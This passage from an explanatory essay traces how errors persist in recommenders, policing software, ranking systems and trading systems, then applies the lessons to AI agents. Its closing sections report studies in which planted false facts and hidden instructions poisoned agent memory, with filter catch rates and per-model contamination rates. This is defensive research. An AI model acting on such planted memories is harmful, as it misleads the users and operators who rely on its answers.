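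Suppose a shop sells two kettles and shows each visitor only one of them. The steel kettle gets clicks from 5% of the visitors who see it, and the glass one from 8%. The shop's recommender first shows each kettle 20 times. The chance that nobody clicks on the glass kettle is 0.92²⁰, or 19%. If that happens and the steel kettle gets at least one click, the recommender scores the glass kettle at zero and shows only the steel one from then on. More visitors won't change the glass kettle's score, because none of them see it.

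The loop tends to preserve scores that are too low but correct scores that are too high. If early luck had given the steel kettle too high a score, the system would have shown it often, and the new click data would have brought the score down to 5%.

The usual remedy is exploration, or occasionally showing items with low scores. If the shop shows the glass kettle to one visitor in 100, about eight of every 10,000 visitors will click on it, which is enough to reveal the mistake. Exploration costs the shop some sales when the low scores are right.

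### Early luck in an urn

The Pólya urn is a simple model of such a loop. It starts with one red and one black ball. You draw a ball at random, return it, and add another of the same color. In a shop that shows each product in proportion to its past clicks, the red balls could stand for clicks on one product and the black balls for clicks on another.

The first draw is red with probability 1/2. If it is red, the urn holds two red balls and one black, so the next draw is red with probability 2/3. The chance of two reds is therefore

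1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

By symmetry, the chance of two blacks is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After 1,000 draws, every number of reds from 0 to 1,000 is still equally likely, so a red share near 5% is as likely as one near 50%.

Within any one urn, however, the share settles. Once there are 1,000 balls, another ball changes the share by less than 0.1 percentage points. The first few draws matter most. After one red draw, red has a 75% chance of holding the majority in the long run, and after two red draws it has an 87.5% chance, even though red is no better than black.

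An early lead in the urn stays the same on average. If red has two-thirds of the balls now, its expected share at any later time is also two-thirds. The lead lasts because nothing corrects it, so an error can persist this way without crossing the growth threshold. More initial data reduces the role of luck. If an urn starts with 100 balls of each color, red's share ends up between about 43% and 57% in 95% of cases.

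### Patrols and crime records

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues applied urn models to software that uses crime records to decide where to send police. Kristian Lum and William Isaac had already simulated one such program, PredPol, with data from Oakland, California, and found that it kept sending officers back to the same neighborhoods.

In the simplest version of the urn model, one officer patrols one of two areas each day, chosen by the color of a ball drawn from an urn. If the officer finds a crime, the urn gains a ball of that area's color. Nobody records crime in the other area. When both areas have the same crime rate, this is a Pólya urn that runs slowly, because on many days the officer finds nothing. The long-run division of patrols then depends on the starting records and on luck.

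When the crime rates differ, the model eventually sends every patrol to the area with the higher rate. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one area and 11% in the other, the second area ends up with all the patrols, although it has only 52% of the crime.

The shift toward the area with more crime can take a very long time. The second area's count grows roughly as the first area's count to the power 1.1, the ratio of the two crime rates. The first area's count therefore has to grow about a thousandfold before the ratio between the counts doubles. The shift is faster when the system deletes old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland areas with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, with each record having a 1% chance of deletion per round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the share of patrols going to the busier area approached 100%, although that area had 56.7%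 of the crime.

Crimes that residents report reduce the bias because they don't depend on where the officer went. Ensign and colleagues emphasize that these reports don't remove it completely, but under their formula, reports can remove most of it. If reports carry half the weight in the example with rates of 10% and 11%, the first area gets 46.4% of the patrols in the long run, close to its fair share of 47.6%. This assumes that residents everywhere report crimes at the true rate, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic.

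They also proposed a correction that changes only the data the software receives. If police go to area A on 90% of days, the operator discards 90% of the crimes that officers discover there, and only 10% of those they discover in area B. The expected number of new records per day is then

A: 0.9 × 0.1 × A's crime rate

B: 0.1 × 0.9 × B's crime rate.

The factor of 0.09 is the same for both, so the records accumulate in proportion to crime. When the researchers filtered PredPol's data this way, its predictions fluctuated around the right ratio but remained noisy. Weighting each record by the inverse of the chance of a patrol would have the same effect without discarding data.

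A shop could correct its click log similarly if it recorded the probability of showing each item. But weighting can't correct for the missing data on the glass kettle, because the kettle has no chance of being shown and so the log has no records of it to weight.

### When does retraining settle?

The runaway patrols raise the question of when repeated retraining reaches a stable result. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) answered it for a broad class of models. They call a prediction "performative" if acting on it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default on a loan and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

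To put invented numbers on this, suppose that 5% of a group of borrowers would default at the normal rate, and that each percentage point of predicted default raises the actual default rate by half a point. The bank retrains after each round of loans, so

next prediction = 5% + 0.5 × current prediction.

A bank that first predicts a 30% default rate will next predict 20%, then 15%, then 12.5%, and settle at 10%. If each point of predicted default instead raised actual default by more than a point, the prediction would keep rising until something else stopped it.

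The general condition has the same form. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, states that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

ε measures how much the data shift when the model changes. γ measures how sharply the loss, the model's penalty for wrong predictions, curves around its minimum. β measures how strongly a change in the data or the model can alter the loss's slope. In the loan example, with the usual squared error as the loss, ε is 0.5 and γ/β is 1.

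The guarantee holds only if every assumption does. One of them fails in the two-kettle example, because a tiny change in a score can switch which kettle every visitor sees. Retraining still settles in that example, but it may settle on the wrong kettle.

A stable result can be bad even when the condition holds. Once the bank predicts 10%, exactly 10% of the borrowers default, but half of those defaults happen only because of the bank's own interest rates. Retraining leaves the model unchanged, and an engineer who checks its predictions against the outcomes will find no error.

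A stable model also doesn't necessarily have the smallest prediction error. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on a known feature, with strength μ, and partly on the model's prediction, with strength ε. Retraining settles at a model weight of μ/(1 − ε), while the weight with the smallest error is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ and ε both 0.2, the two weights are 0.25 and 0.33. The larger weight has a smaller error because it makes the coin more predictable. If the model were predicting a person's behavior instead, a more accurate model would not necessarily be better for that person.

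Language models can enter the same loop when they are trained on text that earlier models wrote. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated what they call model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on such text lose rare content first and then deteriorate. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that keeping the original data alongside the new text limits the damage.

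### Simulated users

Researchers first studied the recommendation loop mainly in simulations, where they could know each user's true tastes. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. At each step, ten new items appeared and every user picked one item based on personal taste and how high the system ranked it. Four of the six systems used common methods, such as ranking by popularity or by the choices of similar users. For comparison, the fifth ranked items at random and the sixth used every user's true tastes.

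The researchers paired similar users and measured how much their choices overlapped. When a system was trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above the level under ideal recommendations and then returned to it. When it was retrained at every step, all four common methods made users' choices more alike than ideal recommendations would have, and the effect kept growing without making users better off. The users who benefited least from the recommendations were generally those whose choices became most like other users'.

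Tastes never changed in this simulation, so the growing similarity came from training on data that earlier recommendations had shaped. In a preliminary test, reweighting the data, much as in the policing correction, reduced the similarity and improved the recommendations.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) also lets a simulated user's tastes change. Each system showed the user five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Every time the user saw an item, their interest in it shifted slightly, in a direction that depended on whether they clicked. Every system except one that chose at random soon showed almost nothing but the same five items.

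A system that always had exact data on the user's current interests changed those interests faster than systems that estimated them from clicks. So interests could narrow even when the scores were right. The best remedies were continued random exploration and a steady supply of new items, though new items did not stop the narrowing when the system had exact data.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that exposure changes interest. Jiang and colleagues proved that under mild conditions, interest in an item that a user sees repeatedly must drift to an extreme. The simulation shows how quickly that happens under different systems, but not whether real people behave this way.

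*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) uses real data on online shopping and music streaming to simulate the feedback loop between recommendations and users' choices. When simulated users followed recommendations at a fixed rate, the variety of what each user consumed fell over time with every recommender tested.

### Do real platforms show the same pattern?

The evidence from real platforms is mixed. In *PersonaAct* (2026), automated accounts with assigned personalities watched videos on Bilibili, a Chinese platform, and their recommendations covered fewer categories as they watched. Some of this narrowing is what a recommender is meant to do, because it has no data on a new account and has to start with a broad mix.

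*A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025) followed users for seven days. By one measure, viewing narrowed among people who watched fewer than three videos a day but stayed level among those who watched more or exactly three. If clicks drove the narrowing, we would expect the most active users to narrow fastest, because they supply the most data. But a week is short, and the active users' recommendations may have narrowed long before it began.

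The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that ran for about a week in spring 2022 on one of China's largest short-video platforms. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 users in a campaign against late-night viewing with 100,000 users outside it. In the campaign videos, 28 celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the videos' ranking scores for each user in the campaign until that user had received one.

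The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% that week. The platform then stopped raising the scores, but late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks before the difference faded. Games' share of recommended videos, normally 3.92%, rose by about 4% in relative terms over the eight weeks after the campaign, while the share for videos about books fell by 2.4%.

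Luo and colleagues think the system had been showing some users too little celebrity content and learned this only when the campaign made it show them more. If so, the celebrity videos are a real-world version of the glass kettle. The randomized comparison is good evidence that a brief change in what people see can have effects that last for weeks, but it is less clear that the system's learning caused them. Users also became more likely to watch what the system recommended, so their own behavior may have changed. The system takes the time of day into account, so people who watch more at night may get more games for that reason alone.

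The effect is also surprisingly large for a single video of under 30 seconds. Only 18% of the users in the campaign received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others. If the reminders caused the whole difference, late-night use rose by 93% among people who received one because of the campaign. Whatever the cause, the effect shrank over the following weeks, which looks more like the loan model settling than like the runaway patrols.

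*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a Netflix experiment that provides some evidence against ever-greater concentration of consumption. The experiment covered more than 8.5 million subscribers from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, and the other received each improvement as Netflix released it.

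The improvements moved recommendations away from the most popular 5% of titles and toward moderately popular ones. A standard measure of concentration, the sum of the squared shares of all titles, fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for viewing. People also watched 0.37% more. The least popular half of the catalog hardly gained. Aridor and colleagues explain that recommenders fall back on popular titles when they have too little data about others, and that better algorithms can learn more from the same data.

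All of the researchers worked at Netflix. Their experiment also compares better algorithms with older ones. It doesn't compare a system that retrains on its own log with one that doesn't, so retraining could still favor popular titles in both groups. But the experiment shows that a recommender in long use can become less concentrated as engineers improve it.

### A test can share the loop it is testing

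Companies usually compare two versions of a recommender in an A/B test, in which a random group of users gets the new version. The recommender's feedback loop can bias that comparison. Zheng and Zhao (2025), who work at the games platform Roblox, point out in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* that both versions often train on data that mostly reflects the old one. If the new version would promote a neglected game, a small test may not produce enough plays for the game to catch on.

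*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes a new thumbnail format that had no significant effect in tests but improved results after launch. The paper calls the problem with such tests "symbiosis bias" because each version depends on data from the other. It gives no figures for the thumbnail example, and part of the gain may have come from creators who redesigned their thumbnails once everyone could see the new format. Still, a company that relies on such tests may reject the change that would have corrected a lasting error.

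The bias should generally favor the version with the most traffic. At Netflix, that was the improved system. Only a small fraction of subscribers had the old recommender, so the test may have made the improvements look somewhat better than they were.

### Facebook's missing demotions

A ranking system can also have a lasting fault that doesn't depend on retraining. Facebook ranks some posts lower instead of deleting them, such as those its outside fact-checkers have rated false. In October 2021, its engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed, the main list of posts a user sees. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content over six months* (2022), which draws on an internal report, describes what they found.

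The system failed to demote posts from accounts that had repeatedly spread misinformation, and views of those posts rose by as much as 30%. It also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media, which Facebook had promised to stop recommending after the invasion of Ukraine. The engineers could not find the cause. The surge subsided after a few weeks and then returned several times, until they fixed the ranking on March 11, 2022. The headline's "six months" rounds up the little over five months between the beginning of October and that fix.

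According to the internal documents, the bug dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021, at least 21 months later. That was several times as long as the engineers then needed to fix it. Its later on-and-off behavior would have made it harder to trace, as happened with Cloudflare's feature file.

The scale of the bug is disputed. According to the internal report, as many as half of all News Feed views were potentially at risk. Joe Osborne, a spokesperson for Facebook's parent company, Meta, confirmed the bug and said the company had detected inconsistencies on five occasions, each with small, temporary increases in its internal measures. But he said The Verge had "vastly overstated" the problem (The Star, *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook*, 2022) and that the bug affected very few views because most posts are not eligible for demotion (The Jakarta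 Post, *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook*, 2022).

Both accounts could be true. A fault in a shared ranking step can reach half of all views but change only the few that involve a post the system should have demoted. We can't calculate the harm from either figure without knowing the number of those posts.

Repairing the ranking code did not by itself remove the clicks those posts had already collected. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come closer to breaking the rules. If those clicks stayed in the training data, the ranking model could have kept learning from them after March 11, though Osborne said the bug had no meaningful long-term effect on Meta's metrics.

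## How did trading systems turn small faults into large losses?

Trading systems commit real money within milliseconds, so a fault can cost a firm hundreds of millions of dollars in less than an hour, whereas a recommender's mistakes can take weeks to show up in what people watch. Some trading losses came from a mistake inside one firm. Others spread between firms through market prices, although no firm's software had malfunctioned.

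### Knight Capital's eighth server

In 2012, the broker Knight Capital handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of August 1, it lost more than $460 million on trades it made in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the loss to code that a technician had failed to copy. These details come from the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

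Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller orders for the exchanges. It ran on eight servers, which still contained code for a function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending small orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't test Power Peg again. Power Peg could no longer stop sending orders, but this did no harm while it stayed off.

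In July 2012 Knight wrote new router code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was due to start on August 1. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time, starting on July 27. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. The same flag now started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

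The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, when the router began handling orders for pre-market trading. By the 9:30 opening, an internal system had sent 97 emails to a group of employees with the error "Power Peg disabled." The employees had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it cost Knight any money, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them.

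After the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders for customers whose orders were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that they were complete but did not pass this on to the router. The old code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 trades per customer order.

Knight's engineers searched for the cause while the router was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This rollback made Power Peg respond to the flag on those servers too. If the router spread orders evenly, the share of flagged orders reaching the old code rose from one-eighth to all. The SEC doesn't say how many trades this added. It says the 212 orders arrived before the market opened, so they may not include orders the rollback affected.

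Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The unwanted trades built up in an account with a $2 million limit. At the morning's average pace, Knight would have exceeded that limit in less than a second. No software stopped the orders once the account passed the limit, so enforcement depended on employees watching a screen that didn't display it.

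Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under its rule on brokers' access to markets. The SEC found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the accident. It also criticized Knight's response to an accident in October 2011, when a trading desk lost nearly $7.5 million by using leftover test data in live trading. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

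The fault repeated at about 90,000 trades a minute, but the unwanted trades did not trigger more errors, because none of them created a new customer order. The harm was the usual product of error rate, traffic and time, and it grew faster after the rollback because more orders reached the bad code.

### A number in the wrong field at Citigroup

Citigroup's trading loss of May 2, 2022 began with a typing error. A trader in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. A tool for building such baskets was unavailable, so the trader used the order system directly and typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. This created an order for 58 million units of an index priced at about $7,684 each, or a basket worth $444 billion.

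The trader did check the total, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) in which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the bank. But a data feed was down, so the system used −1 for the missing price and displayed a total of −58,000,000, which matched the 58 million the trader expected except for the minus sign.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. The warning about the basket's total value showed no amount because the market data was missing. The trader overrode all the warnings that traders could override. A last box showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK."

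| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Left after limits that traders can't override | 291 | $196 billion |
| Left after checks by the trading program | 284 | $189 billion |
| Left after suspensions during trading | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader canceled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls blocked or suspended about 94% of the basket's value. Most of the rest remained unsold only because the program was spreading its sales over the day. After about ten minutes the trader noticed that the desk's position looked wrong and canceled the order four minutes later. By then Citigroup had sold 24 times as much as the trader intended, and an index of European shares had fallen by just over 4%. The bank lost $48 million.

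Whether this was one bad input or a failure of the controls around it is debatable. *Final Notice* (2024), from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), Britain's other main financial regulator, names the trader's mistake as the immediate cause but blames weak controls for letting the orders reach the market. The best evidence for that view is that Citigroup's New York desk had had a firm limit on the total value of a basket since 2013, while the London desk had none. The New York limit stood at $4 billion in 2022 and would have blocked the whole order.

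Citigroup's other controls did little. The bank had loosened a limit on price movements from 5% to 15% at the start of the pandemic and had not reviewed it since. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts. A third team's software filtered out 226 of 234 notices of suspended orders, and that team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader had canceled. The bank had tested each system separately but never the path of an order through all of them. The PRA had been criticizing Citigroup's trading controls since 2018.

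Citigroup had both kinds of error. The typing error affected one basket and ended when the trader canceled it, but the missing limit exposed every basket the desk traded and would still have been there for the next typing error. The missing limit resembles the missing barrier between Replit's agent and the live database. The missing market data was also a common-cause failure, because it weakened two checks at once: the displayed value and the warning about the total.

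### The Flash Crash of 2010

On May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered in a little over half an hour. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) traced the start to a mutual fund company, which the media identified as Waddell & Reed. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (Marron, 2010) reproduces the main part of their findings. At 2:32 p.m., when investors were already nervous, the company started a program to sell $4.1 billion of E-minis (75,000 futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index).

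The program was set to target sales equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and it sold all the contracts in 20 minutes. The company's last sale of that size took more than five hours, using manual trading and programs that also considered price and time.

Much of the trading volume that afternoon came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, quickly passing contracts to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official report, which called this a "hot potato" effect. In the most intense phase, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The high volume therefore didn't indicate plenty of buyers, as it usually would, but the selling program responded to it by selling faster.

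A simple calculation shows when such a loop would run away. Let V₀ be the number of contracts that others would trade in a minute anyway, and let m be the number of trades that follow from each contract the program sells, including the first sale. Then

next minute's volume = V₀ + 0.09 × m × this minute's volume.

With m = 5, the volume settles at about 1.8 times V₀. It keeps growing only if 0.09 × m is at least 1, which would require each contract to change hands about eleven times. The real value of m is unknown and must have varied from minute to minute, but the calculation shows that a runaway loop depended on how other traders reacted as well as on the program's rule.

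Falling prices caused further sales. Some investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls below a chosen level, and other traders sold to reduce their risk. By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. Terrence Duffy, executive chairman of the exchange operator CME, testified that the price had just fallen 12.75 points in about half a second on sales of only 1,100 contracts (Duffy (2010)).

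That drop triggered an automatic safeguard, which paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. When the market reopened, the price stopped falling and then rose by more than 40 points in three minutes. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with giving buyers time to return. CME was judging its own safeguard, but the timing supports its explanation.

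The market for individual stocks had no comparable pause, and some stocks kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Within weeks, the SEC was working with the exchanges on pauses for single stocks after large price moves. Trading also halts across the whole market when the S&P 500 falls by 7%, 13% or 20%, according to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

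### What caused the crash?

The selling program can't fully explain the crash. According to the official report, as quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. It must have sold the other 40,000 in roughly the next seven minutes, about twice as fast as before, yet the price mostly recovered during that time because buyers had come back. The early sales may still have caused much of the fall in price by using up the few buyers there were.

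In *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit" for the crash and pointed to bad economic news from Europe and a shortage of buyers. In 2015, US authorities accused a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, of contributing to the crash with large sell orders that he intended to cancel.

Kirilenko and colleagues examined records of every E-mini trade from that day and the three days before, and found no significant change in how the high-frequency traders' holdings moved with prices as the market fell. But these traders usually held very little. Together with slower market makers, who also buy and resell within the day, they never held more than 6,000 contracts net, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. A program can therefore work normally and still do little to limit a crisis.

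### Funds that sold together in August 2007

Prices had linked hedge funds in a similar way three years earlier, over days instead of minutes. These funds used computer models to choose some shares to buy and others to sell short, that is, to borrow and sell in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. A rise or fall in the whole market should hardly affect such a fund, because gains on one side offset losses on the other. Yet on August 7 and 8, 2007, many of these funds lost heavily while the S&P 500 rose.

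The funds kept their trades secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple fund of this type. It bought the previous day's worst-performing stocks and sold short the best. Its long and short positions added up to eight times its investors' money, a leverage of 8:1. The last column shows what $100 would have become if the fund had kept trading all week.

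| Date | Return that day | Value of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| August 6 | +2.01% | $102.01 |
| August 7 | −4.64% | $97.28 |
| August 8 | −11.33% | $86.26 |
| August 9 | −11.43% | $76.40 |
| August 10 | +23.67% | $94.48 |

A fund that held on would have lost 5.5% over the week. One that gave up on Thursday evening would have lost almost 24%.

Khandani and Lo suspect that one or more large funds had to sell in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. Their sales pushed down the shares they owned, and closing their short positions pushed up the shares they had bet against. Other funds held many of the same positions because they had tested similar ideas on the same historical data and often used the same commercial risk software. These funds lost money too and cut their own positions to limit the damage, in what Khandani and Lo call "unintentionally coordinated" selling.

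Leverage makes the reaction stronger. Suppose a fund with $100 million of investors' money holds positions of $800 million and loses $25 million. To return to its original leverage of 8:1, it can hold only $600 million, so it has to close $200 million of positions, or $8 for every dollar lost. Khandani and Lo calculated that the simulated strategy had become so much less profitable that a fund would have needed leverage of almost 9:1 in 2007 to earn what 2:1 had earned in 1998.

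If each 1% fall in price makes funds sell enough to cause a further fall of g%, the total fall is

first fall / (1 − g),

as long as g is less than 1. With g = 0.5, a first fall of 2% becomes 4%, and with g = 0.9 it becomes 20%. At g = 1 or above, the fall continues until the funds have nothing left to sell or new buyers arrive. This is the same growth threshold as for false notes in an agent's memory, except that here each sale leads to further sales.

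The sharp rebound on August 10 supports this account, because prices would probably have stayed low if the models had stopped working for good. Still, Khandani and Lo called their hypotheses tentative and warned that they might be "far off the mark." In a follow-up, Khandani and Lo (2011) used records of individual trades to revise parts of the account. They found signs that funds had been reducing positions since July, and they dated the main wave of selling to August 6, a day earlier than in their first paper. They also concluded that firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell temporarily withdrew, starting on August 8. If so, a shortage of buyers made the losses worse, as it did in 2010.

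All of this could have happened even if the funds' models contained no mistakes. Cutting risk after a large loss was sensible for each fund, but it hurt all of them when they did it together. Correcting a fault at one firm would have saved Knight, but it would not have helped these funds much.

### What carries over to AI agents?

An accident much like Knight's could happen in an AI service, which also runs on many servers and whose engineers also reuse settings and install updates in stages. Anthropic's engineers exposed an older bug when they removed a workaround, much as Knight's engineers did when they removed the new code. Agents can also fail to stop. Cemri and colleagues found that they sometimes don't recognize that a task is done. An agent with that problem and access to a company's payments could repeat a refund many times, though probably much more slowly than Knight's system repeated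 its orders.

The feedback seen in 2007 and 2010 is most relevant to AI agents that trade. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that wide use of the same few AI models could lead firms to take similar positions and make a market shock worse. The warning is plausible, since different language models often make the same mistakes, and hedge funds' positions became too similar in 2007 with much simpler tools. But it is not evidence that AI agents have already caused such a crash.

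Most agents don't trade, so their errors can't affect one another through a market price. Agents that share a server are more like traders in a market, because when the server slows down, they may all retry their requests and slow it further, as people did when they tried to log in to Cloudflare's dashboard.

People also notice some trading errors much sooner. Citigroup's trader saw within minutes that the desk's position was wrong, because the bank's software kept a running total in dollars. The shop had no similar figure that would have exposed its false refund rule. Other traders have a reason to buy a share when its price falls too far, and their purchases push the price back up, but nobody earns money by finding a false note in an agent's memory.

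Trading halts are the hardest safeguard to copy for AI agents. A futures exchange can stop everyone trading a contract at once, under rules the traders accepted in advance. Agents that use the same model may run at thousands of companies, with no exchange connecting them. The model's provider could cut them all off, but that would also stop the work they were doing correctly.

A pause may not correct the error either. The five-second trading pause in 2010 helped because the market lacked buyers, and the pause gave them time to arrive. An agent with a false refund rule in its memory would do no harm during a pause, but it would read the same rule again when it resumed.

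## How can a lasting error be contained and undone?

Repairing one infrastructure error can stop many mistakes at once. Deleting the shop's false refund rule stops every mistake the rule causes, while a thousand scattered mistakes have no common cause to remove.

A scattered mistake usually ends with its conversation, so nobody has to search for its consequences, but a false rule may already have led the agent to write further notes, files or training data that remain after the rule is removed. A bad repair can also affect as many tasks as the original fault did, as when Knight Capital's rollback activated the old code on seven more servers.

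An operator can limit how many tasks a fault reaches, find it sooner, keep it from being copied into stored data, and clean up what remains. Since 2025, researchers have closely tested ways to protect and repair agent memory. Published measurements of how well the other methods work are harder to find, so the case for them rests more on arithmetic and on the incidents described earlier.

### Limiting how far a fault reaches

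In a staged release, a company rolls out a change to a small share of users first. If the faulty router that spoiled 1,000 answers a day had started with 1% of users, it would have spoiled about ten a day, and an operator who stopped the release after two days would have prevented nearly all the harm.

But fewer wrong answers also produce fewer complaints. As calculated earlier, complaints could take 100 days to reveal a fault that spoils ten answers a day, and by then the company would have given the change to everyone. A staged release therefore helps mainly if somebody watches the small group closely, ideally by comparing it with users who don't yet have the change. Gradual rollouts did not stop Anthropic's routing fault or Cloudflare's bad feature file.

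Keeping a separate memory for each user limits an error's reach more reliably. The refund rule came from one customer who wanted store credit, and in that customer's own memory it would have been harmless and perhaps useful. But with separate memories, the agent can't apply what it learns from one customer to the next. Separation also makes some repairs harder, because an operator may have to correct the same fact in 10,000 memories.

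### Finding the fault sooner

A known-answer probe is a question that the operator sends through the live service to check whether the expected answer comes back. The earlier scheme of asking five questions on each of 100 subjects would expose the refund rule on the day it was run. Running all 500 probes every day would add 50% to the agent's 1,000 daily questions, while running them once a week would add about 7%. With weekly probes, a fault that began at a random time would last three and a half days on average, and the refund rule would cause about 140 wrong answers instead of 1,000.

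Probes should use the same memory, router and caches as customers' questions, but the agent shouldn't save anything from them. *Remembering More, Risking More*, which studies how an agent's safety changes as its memory fills up, tests the agent with a fixed set of questions on read-only copies of the memory. Because the questions stay the same, different answers suggest an effect of the memory rather than a change in what users ask.

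User reports are easy to collect and have revealed faults that tests missed, including some at Anthropic. They work poorly for errors that look plausible, since a customer who doesn't know the refund policy has no reason to complain about wrongly being given store credit.

A second model can also check every answer. This can catch unrelated errors, but it misses those caused by a bad source if the checker relies on the same source. In the returns example, the shop's agent gave 30 unrelated wrong answers a day and about seven more because the returns page was outdated. Suppose a checker catches 90% of the unrelated errors but searches the same document store. It removes 27 of the 30 but approves all seven wrong answers about returns, because they agree with the page. Overall accuracy rises from 96.3% to 99%, but most customers who ask about the returns period still get the wrong answer.

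The checker needs evidence that does not come through the suspect part, such as the policy file the shop's managers maintain. Comparing many answers can also help, because a sudden rise in refunds paid as store credit would be suspicious even to someone who had never read the policy.

### Can a review keep false notes out of memory?

Reviewing notes before they are saved could greatly reduce errors, as it did in the earlier model of imitation, but only if the reviewer can recognize a false note. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) reports tests of the filter in Aegis, a memory system built by Karunanidhi's company. The filter caught 83% of hidden instructions in a separate test, but it refused none of 360 plainly worded false statements. One was that a user had 15 Spotify playlists, when the true number was 20. Nothing in the wording reveals the error, so a reviewer would need outside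 evidence to catch it.

Those statements made up only 1.2% of the memory, yet they lowered accuracy on a standard memory test from 85% to 30%. Karunanidhi had written them to match the questions in the test, so the same number of accidental errors would probably lower accuracy less.

Aegis also ranks memories from trusted sources higher. This had no detectable effect at the setting the company shipped. A stronger setting raised accuracy from 32% to 70% in a memory where most of the untrusted entries were harmless. But when the needed facts came from untrusted sources, the search found them for none of the 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%.

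### Do warning labels work?

A system can instead show the model where a memory came from and let the model decide how far to trust it. The talk abstract *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default* reports a controlled test in which a warning label reduced contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. The label warned agents that another agent had written the stored text and that it might be out of date. The abstract's author, Argha, works for Arcade.dev, which sells software for AI agents.

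The abstract gives no sample size or model names and does not define the "one class of context contamination" it measured. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Your agent’s memory is a software supply chain* (2026) repeated the figure and called it "a large improvement and a terrible security boundary." That description is fair, because the measure still fails a third of the time.

A better-documented test shows how much the result depends on the model. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) simulated an office assistant over 60 sessions and planted 150 false facts or instructions per model in documents the assistant read. In one condition, the model saw a label on each memory that came from an outside document. In another, software also enforced the labels, so the assistant could not act on an untrusted memory until the user confirmed it. The table gives the share of planted items that later caused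 a wrong action.

| Model | No labels | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

The remaining 5% for Llama came from a simulated user who approved one false confirmation in ten. The planted texts were simple and did not adapt to the defense, so a determined attacker might succeed more often.

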